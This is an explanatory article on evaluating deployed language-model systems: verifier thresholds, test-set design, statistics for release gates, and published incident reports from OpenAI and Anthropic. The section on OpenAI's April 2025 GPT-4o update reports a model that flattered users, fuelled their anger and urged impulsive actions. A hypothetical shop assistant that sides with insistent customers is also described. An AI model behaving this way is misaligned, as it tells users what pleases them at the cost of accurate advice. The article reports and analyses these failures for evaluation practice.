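# Offline and online evaluation of deployed language-model systems, and re-validating verification thresholds when the generator changes

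## The parts of a deployed language-model system and where each can be measured

A deployed language-model system is software that passes users' requests to a language model and acts on what the model returns. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists the system's other parts as the data pipelines, the serving infrastructure, the applications that use the output and the people who run the system. A fault in any part can give a user a bad answer even when every server is up and every response is in a valid format.

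The operator of a deployed language-model system, meaning the organisation that runs it, can measure its quality offline or online. Offline evaluation runs the system on a fixed dataset, away from users, usually before a change ships. Online evaluation measures it on real traffic, through experiments or continuous monitoring. Many operators also add a verifier, a check that scores an output without being given the correct answer. The verifier may be a program, a trained classifier or a second language model, usually called a judge. The system releases outputs that score at or above a threshold and holds the rest for review.

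The examples from here on use an invented support assistant for a shop. It answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and accounts, and writes 100,000 answers a week. Its figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

### One request, from question to reaction

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant whether a damaged parcel still qualifies for a refund after 30 days. The assistant's software first assembles the text the model will read. This text includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), passages on refunds that a search step finds in the shop's help pages, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the customer's question. The generator then uses this text to draft an answer. "Generator" means the language model in one exact version and configuration. The configuration includes reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works on a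 problem before it answers. Changing that setting from high to medium therefore creates a new generator, even if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. The support assistant starts with generator A.

The verifier then gives the draft a score between 0 and 1. Drafts that score at least 0.7, the threshold, go straight to the customer, and a human agent approves or rewrites the rest. Finding out how often drafts with a given score are right requires labelled examples, because a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of being right.

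The last part is the customer's reaction, which may be a thumbs-down, a rephrased question, a complaint or silence. Reactions are proxy signals, which are measurable substitutes for ground truth. Ground truth is the correct label for an answer, and it comes from an expert, an exact check or a later outcome, such as the finance department refusing a refund that the assistant had promised. Reactions don't always match ground truth. For example, a customer may well click thumbs-up on a wrong deadline if the assistant states it confidently.

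### Counting the verifier's mistakes

Generator A produces 20,000 wrong answers and 80,000 correct ones a week, an error rate of 20%. The verifier's true-accept rate, t, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. At a threshold of 0.7, the support assistant's verifier has t = 0.95 and f = 0.10.

| Answers per week | Correct | Wrong | Total |
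|---|---|---|---|
| Released automatically (score 0.7 or more) | 76,000 | 2,000 | 78,000 |
| Sent to human review (score below 0.7) | 4,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

So 78% of answers go out automatically and 22% go to human review. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with the same two rates under the names that medical testing gave them: sensitivity, which is t, and specificity, which is 1 − f. In the notation used here, their formula for the share of outputs that a judge accepts, given a generator whose true accuracy is a, reads

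accepted share = (t − f) × a + f = (0.95 − 0.10) × 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.78.

The figure that matters most to customers is the escaped-error share, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

escaped-error share = f × (1 − a) / accepted share = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

The escaped-error share is easy to confuse with f because both have the 2,000 released errors as their numerator. The escaped-error share divides them by all released answers, while f divides them by all wrong answers, which gives 10%. The escaped-error share also depends on a, so it can change even when the verifier has not.

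The accepted share of 78% is close to the true accuracy of 80%, but it does not measure accuracy. The verifier rejects 4,000 correct answers and accepts 2,000 wrong ones, and these errors partly cancel. Lee and colleagues show that the raw share overestimates the accuracy of a weak generator and underestimates that of a strong one. With these values of t and f, the share equals the accuracy when the accuracy is two-thirds.

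Human review produces labels as a by-product, but only for answers in the queue. Reviewers who make no mistakes will find 18,000 errors there. The other 2,000 errors escape among 78,000 answers that nobody at the shop reads, and the operator can't calculate t or f without labels for some of those answers. The operator therefore needs a calibration set, a collection of outputs from both sides of the threshold with ground-truth labels. Choosing the threshold also requires a calibration set, because the operator has to weigh escaped errors against reviewers' time.

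### What can change, and who controls it

Every step on the request's path can change after the operator has tested it, and several of them are outside the operator's control.

| Part | What can change | Who controls it | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Topics, wording, languages, length of conversations | The users | Online |
| System prompt and documents | Instructions, help pages, search settings | The operator | Offline before each change; online for questions the test set lacks |
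| Surrounding software | Default settings, memory, formatting | The operator or a software vendor | Offline, if the test runs through the same software; online |
| Model weights | A new version, or the end of an old one | The provider; the operator picks from what is on offer | Offline before the switch, then online |
| Serving hardware and its software | Chips, compilers, routing of requests | The provider | By rerunning a fixed set against the live service |
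| Verifier | The judge's model or prompt, the threshold | The operator, and the provider of a rented judge | Offline on a calibration set; online on fresh labels |

When operators rent a model through a provider's programming interface (API), the provider decides when the model changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four new versions released under the name "chat-latest" between 5 May and 6 August 2026. An operator that called the model by that name got a new generator each time without changing its own code. OpenAI advises customers to use a specific model in production instead. This removes the largest source of unexpected change, but other parts of the system can still change while the model's name stays the same. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking the serving system, without changing the weights. On 13 March, it repaired the component that reads images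 for GPT-5.4 and noted that quality might improve for some uses.

Specific versions also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews, with exceptions where safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. The version "gpt-5-2025-08-07" shuts down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after the notice. An operator that rents a model must therefore eventually upgrade, and a threshold that suited the old version's mistakes may not suit the new one's. A judge that runs on a rented model is subject to the same retirement terms. Evaluation tools can be withdrawn too, and OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026.

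A deployed model's answers depend on its weights, the hardware it runs on, and the software around it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company serves its Claude models on three families of chips, and in August 2025 a configuration error on one of them, Google's TPUs, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about its coding assistant to three software changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction to write less. The API was unaffected, so testing the model without the coding assistant's software would not have revealed these problems.

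Developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information about a deployed system, according to earlier work cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Published practice is also incomplete. Naveed and colleagues divided a system into five layers (data preparation, the model's own processing, multi-step agent behaviour, serving infrastructure, and the business application) and found that none of their 94 sources covers monitoring of all five, while eight cover four.

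### Three kinds of distribution shift

A test result holds for the conditions of the test. Engineers call a change in those conditions distribution shift. Distinguishing input shift, output shift and score shift is useful because an operator detects each one differently.

Input shift is a change in what users send. For example, the shop may launch a new product, or refund requests may increase in the weeks after a holiday. The overall error rate can rise even if the generator answers each type of question as well as before, because hard questions have become more common. The operator can notice input shift without labels by checking the topics, lengths and languages of the messages in the logs.

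Output shift is a change in the answers to the same inputs. A new prompt, a new model version or a hardware fault can cause it. Sending the same questions again and comparing the answers isolates it, provided there are enough repeats to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. Live traffic alone makes it hard to distinguish from input shift, since both change the overall mix of answers. Naveed and colleagues call any change in that mix "prediction drift" and point out that it does not by itself show that performance has worsened. For example, answers can grow longer because they have become more thorough.

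Score shift is a change in how often answers with a given verifier score are correct. Suppose that in March 19 of every 20 answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 are right, and in May only 16 of 20 are. A chart of the scores could look identical in both months. The generator's mistakes may have become more plausible, or the judge may run on a different model. Or the shop may have shortened its refund period and forgotten to update the help page, so that an answer that used to be correct gets the same score but is now wrong. That last case is close to what Naveed and colleagues call concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and the right outcome. It was the property their sources monitored least, with two of the 94 doing so, probably because detecting it requires fresh labels, which cost money.

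Score shift also makes a verifier's t and f depend on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that the generator's capability strongly affected how well verifiers caught wrong answers, but had a milder effect on how well they recognised right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify sharing a calibration across models rather than do so by default. The support assistant's values of 0.95 and 0.10 apply to this verifier, at this threshold, on generator A's answers.

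### Offline and online evaluation compared

Offline evaluation takes more work at the start and less for each use. Someone has to write and label the test cases and update them as the product changes. A team can then run them on every code change, as Anthropic notes in a January 2026 engineering guide on testing agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Monitoring requires separate work on logging. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a system to separate groups of users and compares the outcomes, needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks to reach a clear result.

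An offline test can also be repeated, unlike a week of live traffic. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters out false alarms from software that scans code for leaked passwords and keys. The team reran its offline test after every meaningful change to the prompt, model, input or surrounding logic, recorded the version of each, and changed one major thing at a time so that it could tell what had caused a difference. The questions and grading stay fixed between runs, but the model may still answer the same question differently each time.

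This control makes the test less realistic. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares answers that 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users got by pasting set questions into their own logged-in accounts with answers the same models gave through the API, with no user history. When the question asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts. On a multiple-choice medical question, the users' accounts produced all four possible answers, a wider spread than the API gave. Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, because the chat products also differ from the API in other ways, such as their system prompts. Whatever the cause, an operator's test that bypasses the product's own software measures a different system. The users' sessions were themselves only partly realistic, because the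 researchers chose the questions.

Online evaluation carries more risk to users than offline evaluation. A wrong answer in an offline test harms nobody, but monitoring finds a fault only after users have encountered it, and an A/B test deliberately exposes some users to a version that may be worse.

The least obvious difference is access to ground truth. Anthropic's guide lists ground truth about how agents actually perform as an advantage of production monitoring, and in the same table lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. Both entries are right, because live traffic shows what the system did but seldom shows whether that was correct. Labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or missing, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. The labels that a product does generate can mislead. For example, a developer may close one of GitHub's alerts because it was false,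 but also after replacing the leaked key, after accepting the risk, or simply to get on with other work. In an offline set, experts can settle such cases once, and every later run reuses their verdicts.

GitHub evaluated its system offline first, then online. On the offline dataset, the system cut false alarms by 95% while the share of real secrets it caught stayed within a preset limit. The team treated this as grounds for an online experiment, not as a forecast of its result. Some measurements can be made both offline and in production. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends logging in production the same automatic checks that run in the offline test, such as whether an answer has the required format or cites its sources. If the two sets of results differ, the operator then has a specific place to start investigating.

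## Building a fixed test set that decides whether a change ships

A release gate is a rule that blocks a change when its offline results fall short of a stated standard. To build one, a team needs test cases, a label for each case, graders, and a pass rule written before it sees any results. It also needs to know how much the score can change by chance, since answers vary between runs and the test cases are only a sample of what users ask. Suppose the shop has to decide whether a shorter system prompt for its support assistant is good enough to ship.

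### Choosing and labelling the cases

It helps to read outputs before writing any tests. *Eval-driven development*, a guide from Airbnb by Girme, Miller and colleagues, advises teams to run about 100 inputs through a prototype, read every answer and sort the mistakes by type. In its simplified example, an assistant that explains a travel platform's policies invented policy details in 15 of 100 answers, wrote too much in 8, refused valid questions in 5 and returned broken data in 3. A general "helpfulness" score could be high despite these mistakes.

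The cases should come partly from a random sample of recent traffic and partly from past failures, which a random sample would mostly miss. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes another Airbnb team that samples by traffic volume, adds extra cases from rarer languages and input types, and includes cases from earlier incidents. The team then runs the set through the whole production path for every release candidate, because components that had passed their own tests still failed in combination. In one kind of fault, the language detector misread a message that mixed two languages.

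Adding extra examples of rare cases to the test set distorts the average score, so the team should divide the set into slices, which are groups of cases that share a topic, language or other feature. If refund questions make up 30% of a shop's test set but 15% of its traffic, the shop has to weight the refund score at 15% when it estimates overall accuracy.

Tidy test cases can make the task too easy. The model in GitHub's secret scanner had to assess one flagged string, but when a nearby variable had a more suspicious name, the model could give a plausible explanation of that variable's value instead. A test with one obvious candidate per case would never reveal that fault. GitHub's team supplemented realistic cases with synthetic ones for rare patterns such as placeholders and missing context.

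For free-text answers, a label has to state what any correct answer must contain, such as "Damaged parcels qualify for 60 days, with a photo", because a tick beside last month's answer can't be used to grade an answer worded differently. Girme and colleagues suggest starting with 20 to 100 cases labelled by experts, and settling any disagreements between them before automating anything. That is enough cases to find common faults, but far too few to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

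The team should also hold some cases back from prompt tuning. If it edits the prompt until every case passes, the score no longer predicts how the prompt will do on new questions. Developers can freely use the remaining cases, called the development set, but the held-back cases are only for release decisions. Near-duplicates, such as two messages from one complaint, should go in the same set. Once someone has used a failure on a held-back case to fix the prompt, the team should move that case to the development set and replace it with a new one.

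### Choosing the graders

Programs are the cheapest graders and suit requirements that can be checked exactly, such as valid formatting, a length limit or a forbidden phrase. Programs that score an answer's similarity to a reference answer are less dependable. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* reports that ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, gave high scores to answers that failed to cite their source, and that BERTScore, which compares meaning, gave high scores to answers with invented file names.

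Judges can grade such qualities, but they must first be tested against people. Girme and colleagues prefer three to five well-tested judges, each grading one quality, to 20 or 30 noisy ones. In their example, a judge of faithfulness to the source documents agreed with the product manager on only 78% of cases because it penalised accurate paraphrases. A clearer rubric and a few examples raised agreement to 88%. A team that revises a rubric should confirm the gain on labels it did not use for the revision. Plain agreement can also overstate how good a judge is. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time. Girme and colleagues therefore insist on including bad examples in the labelled set and suggest Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement. Even a good judge makes errors, so its results need a statistical correction.

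How strict a grader is can decide the result. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored surface formatting. The strict score matters if another program has to parse the output, but the looser one may be fairer if a person reads it.

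A team must also grade both versions with the same judge. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the judging prompts fixed and upgraded the model that graded search results. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. If the team changes its judge, it should regrade the old version's stored answers before comparing them with the new version's answers.

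### Fixing the pass rule before seeing the results

A team with a dozen metrics and no rule for weighing them can nearly always find one that favours the change it wants to ship. GitHub's team first asked what decision the test had to support, then ranked its metrics. It looked for the largest cut in false alarms that stayed within its preset limit on missed secrets and its limits on speed, cost and reliability. The team would advance a configuration with a moderate gain inside those limits, but not one that cut false alarms sharply and missed too many secrets.

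When all measures are combined into one weighted score, a faster answer can make up for a less safe one. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) computes such scores but pairs them with separate gates, which consistently rejected unsafe prompts in a ticket-routing system.

An absolute pass mark requires a minimum score, whatever the old version achieved. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) gives an example that requires 80% for task success, 95% for safety, and 95% of responses to arrive within 15 seconds. Such marks suit a first release, when there is no old version to compare with. They protect less well afterwards, because a system that scores 92% could fall to 81% and still pass an 80% mark. Chance also largely decides the result when the mark is close to the system's true score. With 80% accuracy and an 80% pass mark, the support assistant would fail about half the time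 without any change.

A no-worse-than margin sets how much accuracy the new version may lose relative to the old one. The shop might accept the shorter prompt only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies entirely above −3 points. This is stricter than requiring "no significant drop", which a worse version can pass more easily when the test set is small. With 200 cases, of which 10% change verdict between versions, the interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the measured change. A measured drop of 4 points would then not be significant, so the worse prompt would ship under that rule, but the margin rule would block it. Ten releases that each lose one point can still all pass the margin rule. Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as the latest one prevents this slow decline.

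Must-pass cases block a release if even one fails. They suit faults that are unacceptable however high the average score, such as revealing another customer's address or returning data that the next program cannot read. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models in which Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra metadata. Overall correctness scores can hide such faults. The list should be short, because random variation makes long lists likely to fail. If each of 50 cases independently passes 98% of the time, all 50 pass in only 36% of runs. The team can run each case several times and decide in advance how many failed runs block the release, with one being enough for a privacy breach.

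A perfect result still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With zero failures in 340 cases, r is about 0.9%. If customers ask 5,000 questions of that kind a week, the test result is compatible with about 44 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those questions, and a list of past incidents is not a random sample.

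### Measuring noise with an unchanged system

Part of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, though a provider's servers can still introduce small differences. Yu and colleagues ran their Gemini judges three times at temperature 0, and the rate at which the judges exactly agreed with people varied by less than 0.1 points. But some models, including the GPT models that Xu and Wu tested, do not accept a temperature setting. And if the live system runs at a higher temperature, a test at 0 measures a different generator from the one in use.

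Graders add noise too. At Airbnb, according to Saberidokht, the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, and about three-quarters of model-written reference answers come out differently each time. The team wants to detect improvements of only 1% to 3%, so it stores each reference answer and judge score and reuses them whenever the inputs are identical. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical strings, so much of the variation had come from grading the same text again. Storing scores makes the test repeatable, but it also preserves any mistake the judge made the first time. A team should therefore measure its judge's noise before it starts reusing scores.

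Running the unchanged system through the whole test several times measures the noise directly, because any difference between those runs is noise. If the shop runs its current prompt twice on 1,000 cases and 5% of them change verdict, the difference in score between two such runs has a standard deviation of √(0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 points. A rule that blocked any drop of one point or more would then block an unchanged system about 8% of the time.

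*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that estimating the noise between runs from each run's average score wastes information. Calculating how much each question's result varies between runs, then averaging over the questions, is more precise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from whole-run averages had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

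Repeated runs measure only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. Data noise is the variation that would come from drawing a different, equally good set of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Five repeated runs on the same 1,000 cases can therefore give similar scores that are all misleading, if those cases happen to be easier than usual.

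### Why a paired comparison needs fewer cases

Some questions are easy for both versions of a system and others are hard for both. If the versions answer different questions, one may score higher just because it happened to get easier ones. Testing both on the same questions removes most of this effect.

If each case scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracting the old score from the new one gives +1, −1 or 0. If 10% of cases change verdict and accuracy falls by 3 points, then 6.5% go from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.03², or just under 0.10. If the two versions had answered separate questions, their variances would add. At 85% accuracy, each variance is 0.85 × 0.15, which gives 0.255 in total.

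The number of cases needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (smallest drop to detect)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of the stated size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) derives this formula for paired tests and links it to McNemar's test, a 1947 method that counts only the cases whose verdict changed.

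| Design, for detecting a 3-point drop | Variance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, accuracy near 80% | 0.32 | 2,800 for each version |
| Separate questions, accuracy near 85% | 0.255 | 2,200 for each version |
| Same questions, 16% change verdict | 0.16 | 1,400 |
| Same questions, 10% change verdict | 0.10 | 870 |
| Same questions, 10% change verdict, five runs averaged | 0.06 | 520 |

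With the 870 cases, a version exactly as good as the old one also has an 80% chance of passing a test that it is no more than 3 points worse. With fewer cases, the gate would often block harmless changes.

The share of cases that change verdict is an assumption until someone measures it, and a pilot on 200 cases would give a first estimate. Wang found that, across many benchmarks, the paired variance is roughly accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the support assistant, that is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the table includes a row for 1,400 cases. A minor prompt edit may change fewer verdicts.

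The last row of the table averages five runs of each version. In the shop's example, rerunning an unchanged prompt changes 5% of verdicts, so about half of the 0.10 is prediction noise. Averaging cuts that noise from about 0.05 to 0.01, which brings the total down to 0.06. The shop then needs 350 fewer labelled cases but has to generate and grade about 5,200 answers instead of 1,740. That is worthwhile when labels are expensive and a program can do the grading. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and that averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

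Real comparisons often fall short of these numbers. Kotawala re-examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that 11 had too few questions to detect the reported gap at the same standards. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that several common sample-size calculators are designed for separate groups, and that users who adjust their output for pairing by the usual shortcut get about half the correct number, for example 515 cases instead of 1,028.

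The formula assumes that cases are independent, but they often aren't. For example, ten questions about the same help page may all fail together. When Kotawala accounted for questions sharing a subject in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten rose from four to six out of nine. The shop should treat related questions as a cluster and add new topics before adding more questions on old ones.

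### Answers the old version got right and the new one gets wrong

Suppose the shorter prompt raises the support assistant's score on 1,000 cases from 80% to 83%. That net gain of 30 cases combines 65 wrong answers that became right with 35 right answers that became wrong. If 28 of the losses and only 12 of the gains are among the 300 refund questions, the score on refund questions has fallen by about 5 points even though the overall score has risen.

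Researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. In the shop's example, it is 35 out of 800, or 4.4%. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image recognition, and Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2021.

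*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, treating every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. On one dataset, 90% of these new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the cases. One update lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples. A fair test of a new model may therefore require retuning the prompt on development cases.

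Flips between single runs are hard to interpret because even an unchanged model produces some. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both small open models, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A single run at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Some of the changes counted as reliable may also be noise. For a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as Cacioli observed.

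Xu and Wu's evidence is stronger and concerns more recent models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. Shuffling the labels produced almost no such changes. All nine comparisons of two models on a benchmark showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points while 6% of the problems got worse. These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary workload, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

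They also checked what one run per model would have shown. Of 175 flips from right to wrong, only 87 were on questions that had reliably worsened. Another 115 questions that had reliably worsened did not flip. A team can therefore use single-run flips as a list of cases to read and rerun, but should not block a release over each one. Repeating the whole set, if the budget allows, also reveals losses that the first run missed.

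Ma and colleagues recommend setting pass rules for slices, since one score for everything is too coarse and a rule for every case would fail constantly. The margins must be realistic, because a slice of 100 cases in which 10% of verdicts change can reliably reveal only a drop of about 9 points or more. Adding slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent slices, each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged system would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. The shop could set firm margins for a few large slices, such as refunds and account access, and use the rest to choose which answers people read.

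Changes to the search step can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that replaced keyword search with three newer methods. When the new search missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases, mostly because the model had already been answering those questions incorrectly. Testing the search step alone would have exaggerated the harm to users, which is another reason to grade final answers.

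Predicting flips without labels would save much of this work, but no method does so reliably. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs in small open models, including the new model's confidence and how much its output probabilities differed from the old model's. The best sign varied with the task and the update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model helped only when this fixed more wrong answers than it introduced.

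## Why tests pass while live quality falls

A change can pass a release gate and still make answers worse for users, because the gate tests only the cases, software and conditions that someone included. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such incidents between April 2025 and April 2026. The companies chose what to disclose, but their accounts give dates, causes and shares of traffic that outsiders could not have measured.

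### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them.

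OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced model designers who talk to each candidate before launch reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no launch evaluation measured it, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable results, and decided to launch.

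The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good.

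Offline and online evaluation both failed here. The A/B test compared the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of clicks, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on them even if its advice was bad. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely, when OpenAI needed to measure the quality of the advice.

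### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the faults were in the servers and their software. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One was the misconfiguration that put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English replies. In the other, a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed an older compiler bug, which sometimes made the system drop the most likely word from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed its load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

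Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that grades only the final result would give full marks to a model that made a mistake and then corrected it. The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain model settings and batch sizes, and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

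Some users saw obvious syntax errors in code or generally poorer answers, while others noticed nothing. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so a few users were affected much more than average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

Users' complaints revealed the faults slowly. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples harder to find.

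Anthropic released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers.

### Anthropic's Claude Code changes, March and April 2026

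On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words.

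In testing, lowering the effort setting to medium made results slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good exchange but was wrong about what users wanted. The session bug, by contrast, got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. The length limit went through several weeks of internal testing without a drop on any of the evaluations Anthropic had chosen.

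Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the session bug caused this too, because dropping the reasoning stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its employees' use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Feedback from users, including specific examples that engineers could reproduce, eventually led Anthropic to the causes. Anthropic detected the length limit's harm to quality only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a wider range of tests than before. On one of those tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus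 4.7 each did 3% worse with the limit in place.

Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, fixed the session bug on 10 April and removed the length limit on 20 April. It promised to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

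### Why the tests missed these faults

A test set measures only the qualities that someone has written cases and a grader for. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, but they had no launch test for it. Suppose the shop's support assistant from the earlier examples starts agreeing with angry customers that they deserve refunds. It would still score well on tone, format and ordinary policy questions. The fault would show only in test cases where the customer is wrong and keeps insisting.

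Typical test cases also start with an empty history and end after one answer, so they can't reveal a fault in how the software handles a long conversation. Claude Code's session bug appeared only when a session had been idle for an hour and then continued for several turns, so an automated test that ran its sessions without a pause would never have triggered it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. It attributes users' complaints to a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, rather than to a single large fault. Some of these were encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long session to make room for more.

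Tests can also miss a fault when the test version differs from the public one. An experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder for engineers to reproduce the session bug. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested external versions.

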